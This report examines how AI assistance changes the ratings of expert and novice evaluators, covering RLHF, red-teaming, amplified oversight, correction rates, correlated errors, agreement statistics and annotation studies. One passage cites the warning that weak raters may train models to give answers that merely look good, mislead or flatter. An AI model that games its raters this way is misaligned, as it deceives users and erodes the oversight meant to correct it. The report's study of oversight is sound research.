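# Expert and novice evaluators when both have AI assistance

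## What expert and novice evaluators do, and how AI helps them

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge their output. Some are expert evaluators with training or experience in the subject, such as a physician who checks medical advice, and others are novice evaluators without that background. Both increasingly work with an AI assistant that finds sources, explains an answer or proposes a verdict.

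If a cardiologist and a layperson check the same chatbot answer about chest pain with the same assistant, and both rate it accurate, their agreement doesn't show whether the cardiologist's knowledge still matters. The answer may have been easy to check, or the assistant may have found a page that let any reader confirm it. Both people may also have copied the assistant's verdict. In that case, the cardiologist didn't use her training, and both would have made the same mistake if the assistant had been wrong.

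### Rating, critique and red-teaming

Evaluators do three main jobs. In rating, a person gives an output a score or a label, or picks the better of two outputs. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers scored AI-written legal documents against a rubric (a list of criteria) and also compared them in pairs. In critique, a person writes down what is wrong with an output and why. A rater choosing between two outputs can be right half the time by guessing, but guessing helps a critic much less. In red-teaming, a person searches for inputs that make the system fail or misbehave. Red-teamers can often see at once whether an attack has worked, but not always. For example, if a chatbot gives instructions for making a poison, it takes a chemist to tell whether they would produce one.

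Ratings matter because developers train on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to a question and raters say which they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjusts the first model so that its answers earn high predicted scores. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the first model directly on the preferences. Either way, the model learns from raters' habitual mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, warn that when raters cannot judge an answer properly, training may reward answers that only look good, including those that mislead or flatter the user.

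Developers also use human ratings to measure a finished model and to check the AI judges that now do much of the routine scoring. Scoring with an AI judge therefore still requires some human raters.

### What experts add, and what they cost

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical case to illustrate how novice and expert evaluators differ. A novice might judge an answer by its tone or length. A clinician checks whether it gets the urgency right, separates established protocols from contested ones, and sounds more certain than the evidence allows. The case is an illustration, not a measurement, and it comes from Forum AI, a company that sells evaluation built on expert judgement. The paper also cites older research finding that experts' intuitions are reliable where a field has stable regularities and gives prompt feedback, as parts of medicine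 do, and tend to fail where it has neither, as in long-range political forecasting, so a credential alone does not guarantee better ratings.

Expert time is expensive. *JudgmentBench* valued 242 hours of its lawyers' work at about $48,500, or roughly $200 an hour, and *Metric Match* (2026) puts an oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour. Crowdworkers are cheaper, though the tasks differ too much for an exact ratio. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowdworkers together cost about £0.41 per example to mark which features of a product or service a text praised or criticised, and each round of work took no more than two days. The sentiment analysis paper also notes that few suitable experts are available for large-scale annotation.

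Pay in the wider market varies just as much. According to figures from the hiring company Deel, reported in ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*, 30% of AI trainers earn $15 to $20 an hour and 6% earn more than $100. Subject knowledge explains some of this spread but clearly not all of it, so an hourly rate is a poor guide to how much a rater knows. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a survey by the job board AITraining.jobs of rates advertised in early December 2026, found that the median for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. The median for red-teaming was $90.

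Experts' time can go further if they write the criteria and leave the scoring to others. For HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes how Mercor, a firm that pays about 30,000 professionals by the hour, has some of them write rubrics that its clients use to train and test models. Writing rubrics is still slow. The 20 clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) took 17.7 minutes per rubric, at a cost of about $29.50 each, compared with two cents for a rubric written by a language model.

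Spending more will not help, though, if AI outputs become too difficult for the best available experts to judge. Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided, usually by giving the supervisors AI help. Jain and colleagues, who worked on the problem at Google DeepMind, prefer the name "amplified oversight", since "scalable" can also mean covering a very large number of outputs. They distinguish assisting the human rater from hybridisation, which collects human and AI judgements separately and chooses between them item by item, for instance by taking the AI's answer wherever the AI is confident. Novices are of special interest here because a layperson supervising a medical chatbot today is in much the same position as an expert supervising a more capable system later would be. Researchers simulate that position in "sandwiching" experiments,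 in which non-experts supervise a model with more knowledge of the task than they have, and experts check the result.

### Forms of assistance

"AI assistance" covers anything an AI shows a rater before the final judgement, and the forms differ in how much work they leave to the person. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking assistant whose output they could show in layers. One of their examples concerns a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C:

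- Search results: the queries that the assistant ran, with links and short extracts from the pages it found.
- Selected evidence: word-for-word quotations from those pages. One says that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day, another that 100 g of raw strawberries contains 58.8 mg.
- Reasoning: the assistant splits the sentence into separate claims and explains how the evidence bears on each.
- A verdict: "accurate" or "inaccurate", for each claim and for the whole sentence.
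- A confidence figure: here "high (95%)". The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted runs, and took the share of the remainder that gave the same verdict.

They also tried a form of debate, in which the rater saw two complete arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". Other researchers use AI critics, which point out flaws in an output.

A rater who sees only the quotations still has to compare 58.8 with 40 and decide what follows. That takes no expertise here, but interpreting two conflicting drug trials would take a lot. A rater who sees a verdict marked "95%" can simply agree with it. Following the AI when it is wrong is over-reliance, and rejecting it when it is right is under-reliance. Either can happen with any form of help, but a verdict makes it especially easy to follow the AI without checking.

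AI verdicts may also resemble novices' judgements more than experts'. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 language models with human judges on 20 collections of rated text. Where the judges gave graded scores, every model tracked the non-experts' scores more closely than the experts'. The researchers speculate that non-experts and models both respond to surface features while experts apply stricter criteria. However, the experts and non-experts mostly judged different collections, so the tasks may explain part of the difference, and the models are now old. If the pattern holds for a given assistant, its verdicts could draw experts towards the ratings that novices would have given anyway.

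Researchers also choose when to show evaluators the AI's view. In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts first scored twelve teaching videos on ten dimensions without seeing it. They then reviewed the videos again with the AI's scores and rationales, but the researchers had replaced some of the scores with ones that were wrong by two points or more. This design lets researchers see who changed a correct score to match a false one. It may understate how often that happens in ordinary work, because people tend to rely on the AI less once they have committed to an answer.

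### Four groups and three comparisons

Experts and novices can each work with or without AI assistance, which makes four groups. The scores below are invented, and show the percentage of items each group gets right when the AI alone gets 84% right.

| | Unaided | With AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60 | 80 |
| Experts | 80 | 88 |

In a comparison of AI-assisted novices with unaided experts, both groups score 80. This result is useful to a company deciding whether to replace its experts with cheaper raters and a software licence. It does not show that expertise has become irrelevant, because only the novices had help.

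The expertise gap is the experts' score minus the novices' score on the same items under the same conditions, so assisted experts are compared with assisted novices. In the table, the gap is 20 points when neither group has assistance and 8 points when both do. Experts' knowledge therefore still gives them an advantage when everyone has the tool, but a smaller one.

The remaining comparison is between each assisted group and the AI alone, and studies that leave it out are hard to interpret. The novices in the table improved by 20 points but would have scored higher by copying the AI every time. The experts, at 88, beat both the AI and their own unaided score. This is called complementarity, which means that a human and an AI together do better than either does alone. If both assisted groups had scored exactly 84, the same as the AI, the most likely explanation would be that neither group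 was adding anything.

Few experiments test both experts and novices, each with and without AI assistance. Even in those that do, researchers can randomly assign the AI assistant, but not expertise such as ten years of practising law. Experts may therefore differ from novices in age, pay or patience as well as in knowledge, and any of these differences could affect how readily they accept the AI's advice.

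### Three meanings of "indistinguishable"

A claim that AI help makes novices indistinguishable from experts can mean that the two groups are equally accurate, or it can make the much stronger claim that they give the same answer on each item. If two raters each label 100 sentences as accurate or inaccurate and each get 80 right, they may have missed the same 20 sentences or entirely different ones. If they missed different ones, they disagree on 40 sentences despite their identical scores.

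Raters who give identical answers may be sharing their assistant's errors, in which case a second opinion adds little. An average score doesn't show how often raters catch those errors, so some studies also report a correction rate, the share of items the AI gets wrong that the rater gets right. The cardiologist and the layperson could match on every item where the assistant is right and differ only where it is wrong. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, their overall scores would then differ by at most five percentage points, even though those few items may be the reason for hiring a cardiologist.

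For critiques and red-teaming prompts, the word can mean that a reader cannot tell which ones the novices wrote. This is little evidence of accuracy, because language models write fluent professional prose. A novice's AI-assisted critique may read like a specialist's and still object to something that is not a mistake.

In all three senses, a study that finds no statistically significant difference has not shown that the groups are the same. With a dozen raters on each side, a study can easily miss a gap of several points.

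### Reference answers and kappa

To measure accuracy, researchers need a reference answer for each item, which they treat as correct. Jain and colleagues had three raters specially trained in fact-checking label each sentence, and used the majority label. Goldfarb and colleagues have a senior expert settle ordinary disagreements between experts. For deeper disagreements, they bring in a larger group and count votes if that group cannot agree.

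Both methods produce human judgements, so the choice of judges can bias a comparison. Experts may match an expert panel's answers partly because they learned the same conventions. AI involvement can instead favour raters who follow the AI, and in *EduPanel* the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's commentary. The study therefore also checked its results against a consensus that the AI had not influenced, which averaged the experts' twelve blind scores for each item after dropping the highest and lowest. Jain and colleagues expect reference answers to become harder to collect as AI improves, and think there may already be no good way to collect them for some subjects, such as moral reasoning.

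Where ratings are scores on a scale, simple percentages of agreement can mislead, because raters will sometimes agree by luck and because a near miss is not as bad as a wild one. Quadratic weighted kappa deals with both problems. Suppose an expert and two novices score ten answers from 1 to 3:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
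| Novice A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Novice B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Each novice agrees with the expert on eight answers out of ten. To calculate the weighted kappa, square each difference from the expert's score and add up the squares. Novice A is out by one point twice, which gives 1 + 1 = 2. Novice B is out by two points twice, which gives 4 + 4 = 8. Then work out the total to expect by chance, if each novice had handed out the same scores in random order. Here it is 12 for both. Kappa is 1 minus the actual total divided by the chance total:

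Novice A: 1 − 2/12 = 0.83

Novice B: 1 − 8/12 = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Unweighted kappa treats every disagreement alike, which suits labels with no natural order. Both novices score 0.70 on this measure.

Kappa can also fall below zero. In the tests by Bavaresco and colleagues, the unweighted kappa between GPT-4o and the human judges ranged from 0.84 on a dataset about following instructions to −0.24 on one about conversation safety. No single value is good enough in every case, because kappa depends partly on the number of categories and how evenly the items fall into them. A high kappa shows only that two raters agree, which they probably would if both copied the same assistant.

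## How shared AI advice can make raters look alike

An AI assistant can shrink the gap between experts and novices in three ways. It can supply knowledge that novices lack, lead both groups to defer to its verdict, or make the task so easy that both groups score near the maximum. Average scores can look much the same in each case, but the three cases differ on the items that the AI gets wrong.

### Three routes to a smaller gap

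A quotation can supply knowledge that a novice lacks, as in the strawberry example, where it gives the daily vitamin C requirement that a dietitian would know from memory. Novices can then notice when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from sound evidence, so their correction rate for these errors should rise towards the experts'. It should stay low when the evidence itself is false or omits something important, because novices lack the background knowledge that experts can check it against.

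*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that deferring to the AI's verdict is enough to improve experts' and novices' scores if the AI is more accurate than they are. But the rate at which each group corrects the AI's errors then falls towards zero, and experts may even do worse on those errors than they would have alone.

When there is a ceiling effect, almost every item is easy with AI help, including those the AI gets wrong, because anyone who opens the assistant's links can see the right answer. Experts and novices should then both correct close to 100% of the AI's errors. The two groups really do perform equally well on these items, but the gap might return on harder ones.

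Raters' own confidence may not show which of these has happened. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) reviews research on how AI help affects people's judgement of their own ability, and argues that a novice's assisted work can pass for an expert's because part of the competence comes from the AI system. The main evidence is a set of experiments in which Fernandes and colleagues gave people logic problems from a law school admission test. In the first experiment, AI help raised scores by about three points, but people overestimated their scores by about four. The weakest performers normally overestimate themselves the most, but this pattern weakened or disappeared with AI help.

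### Splitting accuracy by whether the AI was right

A simple formula separates these cases. Let a be the AI's accuracy. Let q1 be the rater's accuracy on items the AI gets right, and q0 the correction rate, which is the rater's accuracy on items the AI gets wrong. The AI is right on a share a of the items, and the rater gets q1 of those right. It is wrong on the remaining 1 − a, and the rater gets q0 of those right. So:

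Assisted accuracy = a·q1 + (1 − a)·q0

Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time. An expert using it has q1 = 0.93 and q0 = 0.45, and a novice has q1 = 0.97 and q0 = 0.15. These figures are invented.

Expert: 0.85 × 0.93 + 0.15 × 0.45 = 85.8%

Novice: 0.85 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 84.7%

The totals are almost equal, yet the expert corrects three times as many of the AI's errors. Over 1,000 items, the expected numbers of correct judgements are:

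| | Items | Expert | Novice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 850 | 790.5 | 824.5 | −34 |
| AI wrong | 150 | 67.5 | 22.5 | +45 |
| All | 1,000 | 858 | 847 | +11 |

Compared with the expert, the novice loses 45 items by accepting bad advice and gains 34 by accepting good advice that the expert rejected. The remaining difference of 11 items, or 1.1 points, is well within sampling noise. The standard error of an accuracy score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. This gives about 1.1 points for each rater and 1.6 points for the difference between them. Accounting for the fact that both people judged the same items lowers the latter to about 1.2 points, which doesn't change the conclusion. On the 150 AI errors, the difference is 30 points with a standard error of 5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

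The same table shows whether each person improves on the AI, which scores 850 alone. The expert corrects 67.5 of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules it 59.5 times, for a net gain of 8. The novice corrects 22.5 and wrongly overrules it 25.5 times, for a net loss of 3. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) call the share of items where the person is right and the AI wrong the "opportunity", and the share where the AI is right and the person wrong the "risk". They warn that q0 can fall even when assistance leaves overall accuracy unchanged or raises it, and they found such falls in their own rating trials.

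A better AI makes the difference in correction rates harder to see. With a = 0.99 and everything else the same, the expert scores 92.5% and the novice 96.2%. The novice scores higher even though the expert still corrects three times as many errors, because there are only ten errors per 1,000 items to correct. The expert fixes 4.5 of them and the novice 1.5, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. With these values of q1 and q0, the novice overtakes the expert once the AI's accuracy passes about 88%. In practice, q1 and q0 would probably change too, since people may trust a better AI more and the errors it still makes may be harder to spot.

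*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides real figures for the formula. Medical trainees new to radiology classified 30 chest scans as benign or malignant, using an AI that got 25 of them (83.3%) right. One group of 84 had AI help on the task but not in the workshop beforehand. They correctly classified 77.2% of the scans the AI got right and 66.7% of those it got wrong, or 75.5% overall. Another 84 had AI help in the workshop as well and scored 81.3% overall. The second group did better only on the scans the AI got right, scoring 84.5% on those and 65.5% on the AI's errors. Neither group came close to copying the AI, and both would have scored higher if they had. Because the AI made only five errors, the correction rates depend heavily on which five scans they were.

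### Knowing the answer and holding on to it

A correction rate depends on whether the rater would have been right alone, and on whether she keeps her answer when the AI contradicts it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, model the two separately for tasks with two possible answers. They assume that a person's errors are independent of the AI's and that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with. In the notation used here, their model gives:

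q1 = u + (1 − u)·h

q0 = u·(1 − f)

Here u is the rater's unaided accuracy, h is how often a rater who is wrong accepts correct advice, and f is how often a rater who is right accepts wrong advice.

Suppose the expert in the example is right 80% of the time unaided and the novice 60%. The correction rates above then imply that when their own answer is right and the AI's advice is wrong, the expert follows the advice 44% of the time and the novice 75%. If the novice followed it only 44% of the time, his correction rate would rise from 15% to 34%, even if he learned nothing more about the subject.

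However, telling novices to be more stubborn could backfire. When the novice in the example is wrong, he accepts correct advice 92.5% of the time, compared with 65% for the expert. If he accepted both correct and incorrect advice at her rates, his total accuracy would fall from 84.7% to 78.2%. He would do better to distinguish good advice from bad, but that often takes knowledge he lacks.

Novices do not always defer to AI more than experts do. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. When the AI contradicted people's first answer, they switched 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. They therefore ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. In five of the datasets, the researchers could group people by unaided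 accuracy. High performers remained ahead with AI advice, but the two groups did not differ systematically in how readily they took advice or how well they told good advice from bad. These groups only roughly correspond to experts and novices, because they came from ranking people within each dataset. The advice was mostly a bare label or probability, which may be easier to dismiss than a page of fluent argument.

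### Correlated errors and the effective number of raters

Developers often collect several ratings of each item and take the majority answer. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), this works only if each rater does better than chance and the raters' errors are not highly correlated. Sharing an assistant can make their errors highly correlated even if the raters never meet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, describes AI help as a new kind of social influence in which many people privately consult the same authoritative source.

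The cost of correlation has a standard formula, which *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives for AI votes. Suppose n raters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If a single rating has variance v, the average of n independent ratings has variance v/n. With correlated ratings, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The panel is therefore only as informative as a smaller number of independent raters:

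Effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five raters count as about 3.6 independent raters if ρ = 0.1, and about 1.5 if ρ = 0.6. Adding more raters soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.6, even a thousand raters count as fewer than two. The formula is an approximation when some raters are more accurate than others. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that it gives the exact variance of the average error only if every rater's errors have the same variance.

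A panel of only AI judges can count as far fewer independent judges than it contains. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% expected from independent judges of the same quality. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The loss was smaller in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where ten AI judges with an error correlation of 0.21 counted as 3.5. Humans did better in Kohli's data, where ten human labels counted as four to six raters, depending on the dataset. That estimate treats the people as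 interchangeable. People would lose some of this advantage if they all adopted the same AI's answers.

If raters in a group share only the AI's advice and the same q1 and q0, the correlation between two raters' errors is a(1 − a)(q1 − q0)² divided by t(1 − t), where t is their total accuracy. In the worked example, this correlation is 0.24 for the experts and 0.66 for the novices. Five experts therefore count as 2.5 independent raters and five novices as 1.4, so any vote weighting that treats the novices as five separate opinions will overrate them.

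The gap between experts and novices is therefore wider under majority voting, at 5.5 points between panels of five compared with 1.1 points between individuals. A panel of five such experts would be right 90.8% of the time, and a panel of five novices 85.4%, which is almost exactly the AI's own score. The novice panel would correct under 3% of the AI's errors, compared with 15% for one novice, because three of the five have to reject the same bad advice. Real experts would gain less from voting than this calculation suggests, since they tend to find the same items difficult.

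AI help can also make raters' errors less alike. He and colleagues simulated three-person committees from their trainees and compared each committee's accuracy with what it would have been if the members' errors were independent. Without AI help, committees scored 70.5%, 5.1 points below that benchmark. With help during the task, they scored 82.6%, only 2.3 points below it. A plausible reason is that unaided beginners, who had just attended the same lecture, misread the same scans. The AI fixed many of those shared mistakes, and the trainees usually rejected the AI's own mistakes. When trainees had AI help only during the workshop, the shortfall grew to 6.4 points, perhaps because everyone had learned from the same AI-annotated examples. Whether a shared assistant makes raters more alike therefore depends partly on how alike their errors were before.

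### When a person adds something to an AI

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how accuracy and correlation together determine whether a person and a machine make a good pair. They had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as cat, oven and boat. People and networks judged separately, so nobody saw any advice. They asked whether a human and a machine together would beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines, which is a stricter test than beating the better of the two members alone.

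In their model, each judge has a hidden score for every category. The score is noisy but tends to be higher for the correct category, and two judges' scores can be correlated. A machine reports a probability for every category, while a person reports one choice and low, medium or high confidence in it. The model uses pictures with known answers to estimate how informative each type of judge is and how strongly their scores are correlated. For a new picture, it uses Bayes' rule to combine the two judges' reports into a probability for each category. It can therefore compare a person's "medium" with a machine's 0.83, and it gives less weight to agreement between judges who tend to be wrong together.

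The pair's accuracy depends on a single quantity, r, and a higher r always means higher accuracy. Let sH and sM be the strength of the human's and the machine's signal, meaning how far the score for the correct category stands out from the noise. If both have the same amount of noise:

r = √[(sH² + sM² − 2ρ·sH·sM) / (1 − ρ²)]

For two equally good judges with strength s, this reduces to r = s·√(2/(1 + ρ)). The researchers' theoretical comparison used correlations (ρ) of 0.33 between a human and a machine, 0.62 between two humans and 0.71 between two machines. With every strength set to 1, r is highest for the mixed pair, at 1.23, because its members share fewer mistakes. It is 1.11 for two humans and 1.08 for two machines.

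A human-machine pair loses its advantage when one member is much better than the other. If the machine's signal is 1.5 times as strong as the human's, r is 1.59 for the mixed pair and 1.62 for two machines, so adding a second machine helps more than adding the person. Steyvers and colleagues found the same limit in their data, where mixed pairs did better only when the members' accuracies fell within a fairly narrow range of each other. Lower correlation would widen that range, but it would still be limited.

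Shared advice would raise the correlation. If it rose to 0.9 between an equally good human and machine, r would be 1.03, barely above the 1.00 of either judge alone. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that advice should be accurate and as independent of human judgement as possible. Their experiment did not compare experts with novices, and recognising a cat in a distorted image is very different from checking a legal argument. Still, in the model, a person is worth consulting only if they are fairly close to the AI's accuracy or make very different errors, which suggests that expertise could matter more as AI improves.

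### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

A trial that finds no significant difference between assisted experts and assisted novices may have been too small or too noisy to detect a difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, say that taking such a result to mean there is no difference is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. Suppose an expert gets 80% of 50 items right and a novice gets 70%. The 95% confidence interval for the expert's advantage runs from −7 to +27 points, so the result is not significant but is compatible with a very large expert advantage. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, point out that researchers can almost always get a null result if their samples are small enough.

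An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. The researcher first sets a margin, such as five points, and then usually runs two one-sided tests. One tests whether experts are at least five points better, and the other tests whether they are at least five points worse. If the tests reject both possibilities at the 5% level, the groups count as equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

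In the worked example with 1,000 items, the 90% interval for the difference in total accuracy between the expert and the novice runs from −1.5 to +3.7 points. Their accuracy is therefore equivalent within a five-point margin, but the result is inconclusive for a two-point margin. For the difference in correction rates on the 150 AI errors, the interval runs from 22 to 38 points, far outside either margin. The same trial can therefore establish that total accuracy is equivalent within five points and that correction rates differ widely.

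A result can also be both statistically significant and equivalent. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared people's ratings of two audio systems on a five-point scale, with an equivalence margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. The interval excludes zero, so there probably was a difference, but it falls within the margin, so the difference was too small to matter by the study's standard.

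The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing it on the smallest effect of interest and fixing it in advance. In medicine, patients can help to define that effect. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain on a 100 mm scale, where patients start to say they feel "slightly better" at a change of 9 mm. Rating tasks rarely have such a benchmark. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which tests whether language models can replace some human annotators, bases its margin on how much human annotators ordinarily vary. That is less arbitrary than a round number, but it makes the test easiest to pass where people disagree most. Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues, in *AI Judges in Design*, use an equivalence test as one of several checks on whether AI ratings of engineering sketches match experts' ratings.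 They also measure how much the two sets of top-rated designs overlap.

To show that novices match experts at catching AI errors, a trial needs a separate margin for the correction rate and enough errors to test it. Suppose the margin is ten points and both groups correct exactly 45% of errors. The 90% interval for the difference between them fits inside the margin only if each group has judged at least 134 AI errors. An AI that is right 85% of the time makes that many errors in about 900 items, but one that is right 99% of the time takes about 13,400. Researchers can use fewer items by planting errors, as *EduPanel* did, but planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than the AI's own.

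## Labelling studies: text annotation with machine suggestions

Text annotators attach labels to passages, for example marking whether a summary is faithful to its source. They now often start from a label that a model has suggested. Annotation studies clearly show how these suggestions change people's labels, but they offer little direct evidence on the gap between experts and novices, because researchers have tended to give suggestions to only one group.

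### The gap without suggestions

Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, compared three expert researchers with 108 undergraduates. Both groups rated arguments from online debates as low, medium or high on 15 aspects of quality, such as clarity and credibility. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa but allows any number of raters and missing ratings. Alpha was 0.40 among the experts, 0.37 among the students and 0.25 between the two groups. The students therefore agreed with each other almost as much as the experts did, but the two groups applied somewhat different standards.

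Selection inflated both within-group agreement figures. An earlier team had picked the three experts from a pool of seven because those three agreed in a pilot, and where more than three students had rated an argument, the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best. The students also worked from simplified definitions, which may explain some of the difference between the groups.

The gap is much wider between experts and lightly screened crowd workers. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) asked people whether a short text was consistent with a source passage. Crowd workers' kappa was 0.07 on 400 examples, barely above chance. The experts, two of the paper's authors, reached 0.49 working separately and 0.85 after discussing their disagreements. They labelled only the 222 examples on which language models had contradicted the dataset's original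 label. On contested examples, the crowd's kappa was about zero. Some of this gap is probably due to low effort by crowd workers, since the researchers had to reject many careless submissions.

Trained novices do far better. In *Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications*, graduate students recorded brain-scan settings from published papers with 94.2% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for a language model. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), which covers the harder task of classifying evaluative language, a model did better than linguists in training and almost as well as a senior researcher. However, agreement was too low for anyone's labels to be good enough to train a classifier. On tasks like these, novices would often improve their labels by accepting the model's.

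### Experts correcting a model's draft

*LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (Goel, Gueta and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's draft reduces experts' work. Annotators marked every medication in hospital discharge summaries, along with its dose, route, frequency and duration, and linked these details to the right drug. All seven annotators had medical backgrounds, ranging from medical assistant to attending physician, and had done similar work. The researchers chose three of them as "experts" based on a 16-document pilot. The other four were less skilled at the task but were not novices in this report's sense.

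Google's PaLM 2, since superseded, drafted the labels, and an expert corrected them. The researchers tuned the drafts to mark too much rather than too little, because annotators can delete a wrong mark faster than they can add a missing one. For comparison, annotators labelled the same documents from scratch, and a second annotator, from the expert group, corrected their work. The reference labels came from a 2009 competition, so language models could not have influenced them.

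The scores below are F1 scores for finding the right words in the text. F1 combines the share of reference items that an annotator found with the share of the annotator's marks that were correct. A perfect score is 1. Times are average human minutes per document.

| | Expert starts (93 documents): F1 | Minutes | Less skilled annotator starts (123 documents): F1 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator alone | 0.900 | 16.2 | 0.792 | 18.7 |
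| Annotator, then expert correction | 0.911 | 22.3 | 0.909 | 30.4 |
| Model alone | 0.802 | – | 0.805 | – |
| Model, then expert correction | 0.899 | 12.0 | 0.912 | 10.8 |

Goel and colleagues found that an expert correcting a model's draft was as accurate as an expert starting from scratch and took 26% less time. They also report a 58% time saving over all 216 documents, but that figure compares one person correcting a draft with two people working in turn. On the documents that less skilled annotators would have started, the model replaced those annotators rather than helping them work faster, which cut the total time from 30.4 minutes to 10.8.

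A full comparison needs experts and novices, each with and without assistance. The study has no assisted novices, because only experts corrected drafts, and its unaided annotators are novices only loosely speaking. The experts' skill clearly mattered, since their corrections raised the model's score by about 0.10, but the experiment did not test whether the other four annotators would have made the same corrections. The expert and the model together were no more accurate than the expert alone.

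### Suggestions on subjective tasks

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) studied 410 crowd workers on a task with no single right answer. They read excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes applied. Some worked alone. Others saw GPT-4's suggested themes as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted options in the form. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

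The crowd's majority vote included 40% of the themes GPT-4 had proposed when workers saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they did, depending on the format. The share of GPT-4's themes chosen by all five workers rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the form highlighted them. These differences were large enough to change a social scientist's conclusions from the data. For example, unaided workers applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, while workers who saw text suggestions applied it to 19.

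The workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt alone and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. The assisted workers reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but their failure rate on questions that checked basic understanding did not change significantly.

Other studies differ on how much time suggestions save. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators marked emotions in 40 text fragments with the model's labels visible. When the researchers hid the labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so they left the labels visible for the next 160 fragments. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) found only a small time saving on a more intricate task, marking the roles that words play in a described situation.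 Annotators accepted 6.6% of the machine's annotations unchanged and discarded 19.7%. Suggestions seem to save time when annotators can accept them at a glance, which is also when people are least likely to check them.

Explanations make suggestions more persuasive. In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 124 crowd workers classified news articles as left, centre or right, then saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation and could change their answers. Workers changed 20% of their answers after a detailed explanation and 8% after a one-sentence one. Their confidence rose by almost half a point on a seven-point scale, and by the same amount whether or not GPT-4o's label matched the reference label.

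### Why agreement rises, and what it is worth

Copying the same suggestions can make annotators agree more even as they become less accurate. Suppose two people choose between two equally common labels, and each is independently right 70% of the time. They agree on 58% of items, which gives a kappa of 0.16. Now both see suggestions that are right 60% of the time, and each adopts them on a random half of the items. Their accuracy falls to 65%, but they agree on 66.5% of items and kappa rises to 0.33.

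Wang and colleagues' results are similar. Agreement among their workers rose from an alpha of 0.18 to 0.28, but the share of answers that matched the reference labels, the only outside standard available, stayed at 47%. The workers' match rate rose from 68% to 76% where GPT-4o matched the reference and fell from 26% to 18% where it did not. The gain and the loss were 15 answers each, so they cancelled out. The reference labels described the publisher's leaning rather than the individual article's, and the researchers treat them as a convention, not as the truth.

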